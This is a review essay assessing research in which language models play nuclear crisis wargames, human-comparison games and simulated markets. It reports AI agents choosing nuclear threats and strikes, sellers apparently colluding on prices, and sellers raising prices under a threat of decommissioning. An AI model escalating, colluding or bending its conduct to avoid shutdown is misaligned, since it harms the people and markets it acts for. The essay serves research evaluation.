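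*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios. Each scenario was a single question with five options, two of which were a nuclear threat and a nuclear strike. The models chose one of these two in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers, mostly the threat. By comparison, at least 268 of the roughly 650 choices in Payne's tournament, or about two in five, were on the nuclear rungs, which also include threats and signals.

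The models and scenarios differ, so the gap has no single cause. Still, it suggests that a menu with nuclear options is not enough to produce Payne's results, and that facing an opponent over many turns, under rules that reward escalation, contributes to them. Free-form moves do not guarantee peace either, since Hogan and Brennen's "hawks" wrote their own moves and still went to war in most runs.

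**Deadlines.** Payne acknowledges in a footnote that his comparison is flawed because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. Two of these put the player's survival at stake, and one includes the phrase "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to that wording. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the eight models they tested chose nuclear options more often. But Payne also mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even after reading that survival required striking first, so the deadline probably explains part of the difference.

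*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a much cleaner test, run in May 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The game is a bare security dilemma, in which each side might attack only because it fears the other will. In every round, two players each choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and last, doing nothing while the other attacks.

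All games stopped after ten rounds at most, but only one version of the prompt told the players this. When they knew the limit, all 80 games ended in war, compared with 65% of the 80 games in which they did not. Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 of its baseline games but went to war in all 20 when it knew the limit. The players often wrote out the textbook argument that both sides should attack in the last round because there is no future peace to protect, which leaves no peace to protect in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first round.

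Chupilkin's result shows that knowledge of an end point can change behaviour on its own. It doesn't confirm Payne's account, in which a losing player gambles near the end. The result may also partly reflect training, since the argument is standard in game theory and surely appears many times in the models' training data.

Chupilkin also tried adding a third player, which raised the share of wars to 81%, and letting players send public messages, which lowered it to 43%. Chupilkin credits the messages with building trust. However, players could read them only in later rounds, and 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first round, as did 51 of the 52 in the baseline. Most of the reduction must therefore have happened before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the mere mention of a public channel made the models more cooperative.

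Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training texts. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so training data doesn't include them. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

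A little evidence supports the theory that models escalate because of the strategic literature they absorbed in training. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. That result would fit the theory if Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more averse to their use, though changing the language may alter other things as well. League and Dawson's first two versions fit the theory less well, because their players had presumably absorbed the same literature and still found ways out. Both the texts and the players' goals may contribute, with the texts supplying arguments for escalation and a goal such as Red's prompting the models to use them.

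**Training on human feedback.** Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Payne suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that looming defeat could override the reluctance but not remove it. Even in its most extreme moves, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Panda and Reddie misdescribe Payne's hypothesis as an explanation of why models escalate.

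In Rivera's study, GPT-4-Base, which was not trained on human feedback, was far more violent than GPT-4, which supports Payne's version. But GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions, and it received a shorter record of past events. Payne admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the point. The developers of Claude and Gemini also use human feedback, so its use cannot by itself explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from them, though the details of the training might.

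### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A fairly simple experiment could test Payne's disagreement with League and Dawson. Researchers would run one crisis with the same models in four versions, with or without an assigned aim and with either a menu or free-form moves. Judges who did not know which version they were reading would place the free-form moves on Payne's ladder. If nuclear use rose with the aim in both formats, that would strongly support League and Dawson's explanation. If it rose with the menu whether or not players had an aim, Payne's results would owe much to the format. It might also rise only when players had both an aim and a menu.

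The same design could test deadlines and scoring. Half the games would announce a final turn, with the rest of the scenario kept word for word the same. Half of each group would replace the territory rule with one that lets the players settle. Switching four features on and off gives 16 versions. Twenty games of each would make 320, as many as Chupilkin played, though Payne's games are far longer. His 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, so 320 would produce around 12 million. Payne has published his code, which would save much of the work. A handful of runs per version would be too few because a model's answers can vary between runs. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

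Changing the prompt cannot isolate the effects of training. To test the effect of the training texts, researchers could take two copies of a model with downloadable weights and train one further on writing about restraint and ending wars, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first copy then escalated less in the same games, that would be the first direct support for Panda and Reddie's explanation. To test the effect of human feedback, researchers would need versions of the same model from just before and just after that stage of training, both already able to follow instructions. Only the developer can provide both versions of models such as GPT-5.2.

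## Do AI players make the same choices as humans in the same game?

Payne's tournament had only AI players, so it cannot show whether people under the same rules would have used nuclear weapons less often. The few studies with a human baseline mostly find that models resemble people in aggregate but differ on particular choices. These are sometimes the choices that organisers most need to predict.

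### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

In the game that Lamparth and colleagues ran, the experts played officials advising the US president on a stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they decided when the ships could fire and whether to use a new AI defence system that could choose targets and shoot by itself. The researchers varied the system's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, the system has killed Chinese fishermen, and China either uses the incident to press its claim to Taiwan or calls for calm. These variations give eight versions of the game. For each configuration of a model, ten simulated teams played all eight, which makes 80 games. (The abstract of the version that Lamparth and colleagues published in 2024 gives 107 experts. The figure of 214, in 48 teams, is from a later version.)

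GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. In a plot of the full set of choices from each game, the models' games overlapped heavily with the experts' and were distinct from random play.

The models differed from the experts more systematically on the remaining actions. All three chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI system pick targets, as long as a human decided whether to shoot. After the fishermen's deaths, all three models chose to increase domestic weapons production more often than the experts did.

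GPT-3.5 seems to imitate humans best by this count. But it ordered the ships to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points (±9) more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did. If the gap was 23 points, either GPT-3.5 or both newer models differed from the experts by at least 11 points on the order most likely to start a war. Other measures also change which model seems most human.

| Measure | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
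|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | – | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Scenario changes with the same effect as on the experts | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The experts' choices depended on China's behaviour but not on the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's choices also depended on the crew's training. GPT-4 comes closest to the experts in the last row, but that row deserves less weight because the researchers classed 12 of the 14 second-move options as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence.

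All three models are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would play, but choosing a measure is still a problem.

### How two sets of games can agree on average and still differ

Suppose 100 human teams and 100 simulated teams play a game with 21 possible actions. The two groups choose each of 20 actions, such as calling an ally or moving a ship, equally often. The remaining action is to fire first, which 2 human teams and 22 simulated teams choose.

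Anyone who used the simulation to estimate the risk of war would greatly overestimate it. If the country faces ten such crises, its chance of firing first at least once is 18% at the human rate and 92% at the simulated rate. A report could still truthfully put the average agreement at 99%, because the average gap across the 21 actions is 20 points divided by 21, or slightly less than one percentage point.

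Suppose a second model is off by five points on each of the 20 harmless actions but fires first in 2 out of 100 games. Its average gap is almost five points, so it looks about five times worse than the first model, even though it is accurate on the most important action, firing first.

An overall score has the same weakness if it gives every action equal weight. Lamparth and colleagues measure aggressiveness by subtracting a team's de-escalatory actions from its aggressive ones. Firing on Chinese vessels and carrying out a cyber operation each add one point. They say that their classification is subjective and that the overlap they found holds only when all actions count equally.

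Researchers could name the critical actions before anyone plays and report them separately, but these actions are often rare, and human baselines are weakest for rare actions. If 2% of expert teams would fire first, there is a 38% chance that none of 48 teams will do so. If one of the 48 did, and 6 of 80 simulated teams did too, the simulated rate would be more than three times the human one, but the difference would not be statistically significant. At a 2% rate, researchers would need 500 human teams to see about ten fire first, which means more than 2,000 experts at this study's team sizes.

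A finding of "no significant difference" on a rare action is weak evidence that a model plays like a human. Designers could write a scenario in which more people are tempted to fire, so that fewer games are needed to detect a difference. But behaviour in that scenario may not carry over to the original one.

### Discussions without disagreement

The human experts argued before reaching a decision, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated teams' discussions as "farcical harmony". Each simulated player speaks almost exactly once, usually to state a preference and agree with the others. In one discussion written by GPT-4, the Deputy Secretary of State would prefer to hold fire at all costs, but immediately concedes that this may not be practical and supports the majority's option. In one written by GPT-3.5, the players promise to come back to some of the options and never do. The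 simulated players still agreed this readily when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

The conversation influences the models' choices. When the researchers varied its length, longer conversations led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts. They also led the models to pick more actions per game, which took them further from the experts. The final comparisons used conversations of about 1,050 words, and the counts of 16, 10 and 9 matching actions might have been different with another length.

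A more damaging result is that "strict pacifists" and "aggressive sociopaths" did not differ significantly in their choices. Six pacifists should hardly ever order a ship to fire. If the model has them play like sociopaths, subtler details, such as the ages and careers that the researchers copied from the experts' surveys, are unlikely to have much effect either, and changing the mix of backgrounds indeed made no significant difference. The overlap with the experts must therefore come mainly from the scenario and the model's own tendencies. An organiser could not use such a simulation to learn what would happen if she invited generals instead of diplomats.

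Persona prompts did matter in Snow Globe, perhaps because each leader received a separate prompt, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had one model write for every player. The studies also used different models and games, which could also explain the difference.

### When the other side can respond

Lamparth and colleagues gave every team the same second move, which makes the teams easier to compare but doesn't show the consequences of their first moves. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that did show them. In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University adapted a Taiwan Strait scenario from Stanford. Nine people played a committee of senior US officials, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine officials. Both committees received the same background and injects. Staff members played China and responded to each committee in turn.

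The human committee was more aggressive than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force to reach a stranded American destroyer, while GPT-4 told the fleet to avoid offensive action. When China blocked trade routes, the committee remembered that the US Navy had escorted tankers during the "Tanker War" of the 1980s and decided to do the same. GPT-4 never proposed escorts and relied mainly on diplomacy. In the last turn, China's players backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 they invaded the Kinmen and Matsu islands and prepared to invade Taiwan.

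The human committee had decided not to defend those two islands, but it had begun escorting ships and warned that the United States would fight for Taiwan itself. Jaffer and Jones believe these signals of resolve explain why the crisis went differently. If so, a model that is only somewhat more cautious than people at each step can end up in a very different crisis because the opponent reacts to that caution, an effect that a study with a fixed script cannot detect.

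One game is not enough to establish whether AI players make the same choices as humans. China's players were Americans, they knew which committee they were facing, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so they may have treated a machine differently from colleagues whose arguments they had heard. GPT-4 also did not answer some questions, and the organisers chose not to ask them again.

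The exercise was meant to compare GPT-4 with human decision-makers, not to predict their choices, so its caution is evidence of how it might behave as an adviser. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted some of its suggestions, such as plans for evacuation and public communication, if anyone had raised them.

The same institute later had a ChatGPT model play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that Russia specialists and the attachés found the model's mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and media campaigns realistic. But they thought the model was more logical and measured than the Kremlin, partly because it never made a nuclear threat. The prompt penalised escalation and contained no profile of Putin's temperament, so some of this restraint came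 from the prompt.

Nobody ran the same game with people playing Russia. Expert opinion is a weaker check than a comparison with human players, because a specialist can judge a move plausible without knowing whether, or how often, a human team would make it.

### Students and six newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* compares six more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with students in four classroom simulations. Groups of students played governments, companies or agencies. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The simulations about the Middle East, the Arctic and rivalry over Taiwan had two rounds, and the one about a wildfire in the United States had one.

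In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16% (Mistral 3) to 33% (Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.2). Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic one, which dealt with tensions over Greenland. The researchers suggest that models and people are more alike when a crisis calls for cooperation than when countries are competing.

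A player choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. At least by this measure, the second-round results and Grok's first-round result are hardly distinguishable from guessing.

The researchers attribute the fall in agreement between rounds to models updating their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation may be that their prompt asked each model to decide for all the actors and both rounds in a single reply. The students discussed the first round's results before making their next choices, but the models never saw those results and so could not update their strategies in response. The mix of scenarios also changed. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had no second round, so it counted only towards the first-round average. The lack of a second round may also partly explain its high agreement.

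The measure is also strict. In one decision about trade with China, the students playing the United States imposed sanctions on Communist Party members, while Gemini cut exports of semiconductor technology by 10% and Grok cut them by 50%. Both models' choices count equally as disagreements, although Gemini's was much closer to the students' in severity. Overall, both people and models chose harsher actions in the second round.

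The human side of the comparison is the bigger problem. The players were students on US graduate courses (the study calls them MBA students), and a model whose choices differ from theirs might still match a foreign minister's. The sample is also tiny, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. There is only about one human choice for each decision, so we can't tell how often a second class would have agreed with the first. Gemini's 54% match would be as good as anyone could expect if two classes usually matched on 50% of decisions, but poor if they matched on 90%.

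The prompt cast each model as an experienced think tank analyst who had to make the decisions, and did not ask it to predict what students would do. A model that followed the prompt well might therefore have chosen differently from the students.

### Choosing a leader

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, used a much larger human sample and a lower-stakes task. They put 748 people into groups of four to discuss Lost at Sea, a survival exercise. Everyone then rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10, the two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one of them. The leader's score on a further survival task decided the group's reward. Every member also did that task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best choice. In some groups, members could see each other's names and pronouns, while in others they saw only aliases such as "Bear".

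When identities were visible, people elected men in 57 of 88 groups, although men did no better at the task. The elected leader scored 14.5% lower, on average, than the group's best member. With aliases, men won 54 of 99 elections, which is not significantly more than half.

The researchers then built a simulated group to match each human one, giving every AI player the background of a particular person. With identities visible, the groups played by Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same person as the humans 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Their elected leaders also fell short of the best possible leader by about as much as the humans' did, and for similar reasons. GPT-4.1 Mini's choices also matched the human ones more often than chance. Qian and colleagues call this mirroring. Claude Haiku 3.5 matched the human elections less well, but its leaders scored only 2% below the best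 member. The researchers call this masking, because the model seems to cover up the human bias and compensate for it.

Gemini also matched people on average but not in individual cases. It reproduced the overall loss from people's poor choices of leader but picked a different leader in more than half of the groups. It would be useful for estimating how much groups lose by electing the wrong person, but unreliable for predicting whom a particular group will elect.

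Claude's apparent fairness in choosing leaders may partly reflect how similarly its players performed. In 93% of its groups, members of different genders tied for the best score, compared with 36% of the human groups. When players perform so similarly, almost any choice of leader is close to the best.

The models also had help from the human players, because they read the transcript of the matching human group's discussion instead of holding their own. Qian and colleagues left out model-written discussions because, in early trials, these had developed in ways not seen in the human data. The study therefore tests whether a model can judge a human discussion, which is easier than replacing one.

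Unlike in the Taiwan game, the players' backgrounds mattered here. When the researchers removed all personal details from the prompts, the models' results no longer matched the human elections, even though the models still had the transcripts. Persona prompts may have more effect when the task is about the people themselves than when it is about military forces.

### Matching the average but not the people

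Simpler games make it easier to see differences that an average hides. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, but two cooperators each score more than two defectors. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to repeat a large experiment in which hundreds of people played this game with their neighbours on a network. The study tried nine models, which cooperated at very different levels, and kept Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to the human one, so some of the agreement with human results comes from that selection.

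In one version, where the players' neighbours changed every round, people cooperated 32% of the time and Llama 4 cooperated 36%. But people differed from one another more than the model's players did, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points compared with 9. The simulation had about the right amount of cooperation but too few unusual players. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists a market experiment with the same lack of variety.

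Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also examined how players reacted to their neighbours. On a fixed grid, Llama 4's probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move differed from that of humans by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the AI players with players who chose at random cut this error to 25 points and made the simulation more human in some respects. So the model reached a similar overall level of cooperation to humans while reacting differently to its neighbours, and there is little reason to expect the overall levels to stay similar if the rules change.

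Models also don't differ from people in one consistent direction that researchers could correct for. Teo reviews 15 studies of strategic games, most of which take their human figures from earlier experiments. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In another game, players try to guess the number closest to a fixed fraction, often two-thirds, of the average guess. According to game theory, perfectly logical players would all choose zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites an experiment in which people guessed about 37 and models about 18. The models were closer than people to the game-theoretic answer in the guessing game, but further from it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where that answer is to defect.

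This is hard to reconcile with Teo's own theory, which holds that models play the textbook solution to well-known games because it was in their training data, while human choices also reflect a limited ability to calculate. The theory predicts that GPT-3.5 would defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, since its training data surely included that textbook solution.

Changing one condition and checking whether people and models respond the same way is a tougher test than matching an average. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with several small open models. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when researchers shuffled partners. Most of the models either cooperated at high rates in both conditions or cooperated more with shuffled partners. A manager who used those models to decide whether to keep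 response teams together would conclude that it makes no difference or that she should break the teams up.

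## How do markets fail when the traders are AI agents?

Markets give researchers a firmer human baseline than crisis games do. In a laboratory market, the organisers privately tell each seller what a good costs them and each buyer what it is worth to them. The organisers can then calculate the price at which trading should settle and the most that the traders could gain, and see how close people come. Nobody can calculate a right answer in the same way for a crisis game about a stand-off near Taiwan. The economist Vernon Smith published the classic market experiments in 1962, and others have repeated them for decades.

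AI agents already trade with real money, so in most of these studies the models represent AI traders, not human ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 agent trading accounts at the broker Robinhood by September 2026, and a Bank of England warning that such agents could set off a market meltdown. Some economists also want to use models in place of human subjects, and for that purpose any difference from Smith's human traders is an error.

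### A market that should settle at $2.00

Smith used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Major stock exchanges work in much the same way. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt his market with 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers. The buyers' maximum prices ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, as did the sellers' minimum prices. Each trader was given only its own limit and could trade one unit per round. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so in theory there should be six trades at about that price.

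The most any buyer would pay is $3.25, and the least any seller would accept is $0.75, so a trade between those two creates $2.50 of value, however they split it. The next pair creates $2.00, and the remaining four pairs create $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and nothing, for a total possible gain of $7.50.

Struski and colleagues filled the market with copies of one model at a time and ran each version ten times, with five rounds per run. The table compares the fifth round with Smith's. Price dispersion measures how far prices typically were from $2.00, so 3.5% means about 7 cents.

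| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Smith's human traders started with a dispersion of 11.8% and mostly improved from round to round. GPT-5.4 mini also improved, but after five rounds it had only reached the level where the humans started. The two larger models did not improve steadily.

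The GPT-5.4 traders averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. In their worst round, the fourth, efficiency was 0.36, meaning they made $2.70 of a possible $7.50. They made too few trades, and the wrong traders often closed the deals. Just two trades would have been worth $4.50 if the buyers willing to pay the most had dealt with the sellers willing to accept the least.

The main obstacle to trade was that traders usually beat the best standing offer by only $0.01, which preserved nearly all of their potential profit. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best asking price is $2.50, the two sides need about 100 such steps to meet. The program allowed 300 turns per round, or 50 for each of the six expected trades, and some turns went to traders who could not improve on the standing offer without making a loss. GPT-5.4's traders mostly waited until the gap had closed. Gemini's traders would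 close a gap of about 50 cents in one step, and GPT-5.4 mini's buyers one of about 25 cents, which helps explain why more trades took place in their markets.

GPT-5.4 also made oddly generous opening offers. The side that opened second nearly always offered its own limit, giving up its entire profit at once.

Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market is a worse market even if the trades eventually happen. The instructions also mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so traders could not judge the risk of waiting. Telling them how many turns remained would be a simple way to find out whether they misjudge that risk or ignore it. The smallest model's success does not show that small models trade better, because the experiment compared only three models and was not designed to test size.

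An exchange full of traders like GPT-5.4 would leave many willing buyers and sellers without a deal. The same behaviour would make a good new auction rule look bad to an economist testing it on simulated people.

### Do AI traders create bubbles?

In a bubble, an asset trades far above the value of the income it will bring. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a laboratory market where people often produce bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units per period with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and after 30 periods the organisers buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

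Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models. Judging by the square roots of the reported squared errors, the average human price was typically about 21 units from the true value of 14. Prices among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o were off by less than 1, and even those among copies of GPT-3.5, the worst model, were off by only about 5. The models' strategies also varied less than people's, as one might expect of copies. Henning and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such markets to imitate human ones or to pilot experiments with people.

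The description "textbook-rational" fits some of the models better than others. Prices in the Grok-2 markets rose and crashed much as they do among people, though far less sharply. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro sold shares for well below 14, which is neither rational nor typical of people.

Two studies from April 2026 seem to contradict Henning and colleagues. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in almost the same market and reports bubbles and crashes like those in human experiments. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Saxena from the one who wrote about market crashers, found that five of 15 models produced speculative bubbles in another kind of market, some larger than those human traders produce. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design.

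| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the price | Traders' orders | Traders' orders | The average of six forecasts |
| True value | 14 | 14 | 60 |
| What limits the price | Traders' cash and a buyback at 14 | Traders' cash and a buyback at 14 | A cap of 1,000 on forecasts |
| What counts as a bubble | A price path resembling the human one | Any price above 14 | A price above 300 for three periods |
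| Human markets | 19 | None | 6, from a 2008 study |

Ouyang and Sui's results are closer to Henning's than their wording suggests. DeepSeek V3 priced the shares almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 70B did worst, with prices typically about 11 units from the true value, roughly half the human gap that Henning and colleagues measured. Ouyang and Sui call this severe, but they ran no human markets, and they count even a price of 15 as a bubble. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since the later Llama 3.3 70B priced the shares almost exactly right.

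Ouyang and Sui show that prompts encouraging traders to follow price trends made bubbles larger, while prompts discouraging it made them smaller. They suggest that regulators could require such calming prompts. However, one of these prompts told traders to prioritize the asset's constant fundamental value, which is easy in a laboratory where a share is always worth 14 but not in a real market, where nobody can tell traders what a share is worth.

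In the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, six AI players advise pension funds by forecasting the price of an asset, but don't trade it. In each period, the program sets the price by taking the average forecast for the next period, adding a dividend of 3 and dividing by 1.05 to allow for interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if everyone forecasts 200, it is 193, so a shared mistake turns out to be nearly correct. Bubbles therefore start more easily than in Henning's market, where traders can run out of cash and a buyback pulls the price down towards the end. People also produced bubbles in five of six groups.

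Copies of o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think produced a bubble in every run, and copies of Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models forecast 60 or very close to it. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, but its bubbles grew in about 7 periods, compared with 16 for people, and then took nearly three times as long to lose half their height. Researchers who used it to predict how much warning people would have before a crash would therefore get the timing wrong.

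The models' familiarity with the original experiment could also distort the results. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models to identify the experiment from its instructions, o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the pricing formula, which was not in the prompt. None of the models could state how high prices rose in the human bubbles, and Qwen3-14B showed no sign of familiarity with the study. Still, o3 is a doubtful substitute for human traders because its training data may have included the human results.

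### Stable models in mixed company

Most of these simulated markets contain copies of a single model, but real markets will not. Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. In single-model markets, two of the six always produced bubbles and the other four never did. Together, the six produced a bubble in 52% of runs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and in some the price stayed stable for 25 periods before a bubble formed. Henning and colleagues had seen signs of this variation in 2025, when they ran three markets with the same mixture of six models. Two stayed near the true value and the third produced a bubble.

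Saxena and colleagues then placed a single Gemini 3 Flash player among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast 60, which earned less than it could have, then switched to predicting what the others would predict. It earned more than they did, and the market's bubbles became shorter and sharper. In the same position, GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend, but more cautiously, so bubbles formed more slowly. GPT-5 Mini earned about 320 points per period, compared with Gemini's 536.

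Both players would have passed a test with copies of one model and seemed equally safe. The player that earned more also made the market less stable, so a firm choosing on profit would pick the more disruptive one. Only one of the mixtures that Saxena and colleagues studied produced such varied results, and markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B always had bubbles regardless of the sixth player. Their experiment shows that mixing models can destabilise a market, but not how often it will.

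### When do high prices mean collusion?

Sellers collude when they cooperate to keep prices up instead of competing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) looked for collusion among five AI sellers in a market with five AI buyers. Each seller valued one lot of metal at $80, and each buyer valued it at $100. Each run lasted 30 rounds, and the sellers could message one another in some runs but not in others. The instructions did not suggest fixing prices.

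When the sellers could message each other, they asked for higher prices, and their prices became more alike. Another model read their reasoning and rated it more coordinated. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. All five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell at any price from $80 to $100, so in theory any price in that range is competitive. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price because it is the midpoint, but an average slightly above it is weak evidence of collusion.

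The sellers' profits were also odd for a cartel. They earned $451 in total with messages and $613 without, although the estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. Dividing these profits by the average margin gives roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers who could talk held out for higher prices and sold less, much like GPT-5.4's traders in Smith's market.

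Agrawal and colleagues also treat a one-cent price cut in a stuck market as a possible signal that the seller wants to cooperate. Struski and colleagues object that in their own experiment, where traders had no way to send messages, both buyers and sellers moved their prices by one cent most of the time.

The same objection applies to high prices in general. Economists can infer collusion from a high price only if competition would otherwise have lowered it. Smith showed that competition does this among people in a double auction, but it may not among AI traders. Struski's Gemini traders averaged $2.24 in the last round, 12% above the competitive price of $2.00, and an investigator who saw only that figure might suspect a cartel. The experiment does not rule out collusion, because sellers can collude without exchanging messages. But GPT-5.4 haggled by the cent in the same way, and its average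 price was $2.00 or lower in four rounds out of five, when colluding sellers would have wanted a higher price.

A better baseline is the same model in the same market with one condition changed. Agrawal and colleagues made several such comparisons. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers who failed to maintain healthy profit margins, the average price rose to $96.26. On its own, a warning that the exchange was monitoring messages lowered the average to $86.24, but it had almost no effect when the sellers had also received the threat. These changes are large and suggest that pressure from an employer can outweigh a warning from a regulator. They don't prove collusion, because the chief executive also told sellers that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, which gave even a seller acting alone a reason to charge more.

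Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a stricter definition. Sellers collude if they jointly earn more than they would under competition and if the others' reactions make it unprofitable for any one of them to stop cooperating. Their experiment does not test the second condition. Three sellers with costs of $10 post prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest wins the sale. A run counts as collusive if prices drift upwards or stay at $15 or more. That happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave the sellers a patient personality. With so few runs, even the difference between none and three could be due to chance.

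High prices are more suspicious here than in Agrawal's market, because a seller who undercuts the others takes the whole sale, so competition should push the price close to $10. To test for collusion directly, researchers could replace one seller with a simple program that undercuts the rest for two rounds and then returns to the old price. If the other sellers cut their prices in response and raised them again afterwards, they would be punishing a defector, but if they carried on as before, they were probably slow to compete.

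### Price wars and fake sellers

AI sellers can also compete so hard that they go bankrupt. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five AI firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost the firms $1, and each customer bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When each customer could see three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% for GPT 5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each figure comes from only three runs, or 15 firms.

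The Gemini firms cut their prices below cost until most had failed, and the survivor then charged more than three times cost. That final price was the result of a price war, though on its own it would look like the work of a cartel.

Better-informed customers made matters worse. When they could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, including Claude. This happened even when Karten and colleagues instructed all five firms never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts.

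The rules of the game may explain part of this. Firms start with $500, pay $2 a day in overheads and lose 5% of their cash to tax every day. A firm that held its price and sold nothing would go bankrupt in about 51 days, compared with 250 without the tax, which gives firms a strong incentive to sell at any price. Karten and colleagues did not run the game with people, so nobody knows whether human managers would have started the same price war. The differences between models are more informative, because all three faced the same tax.

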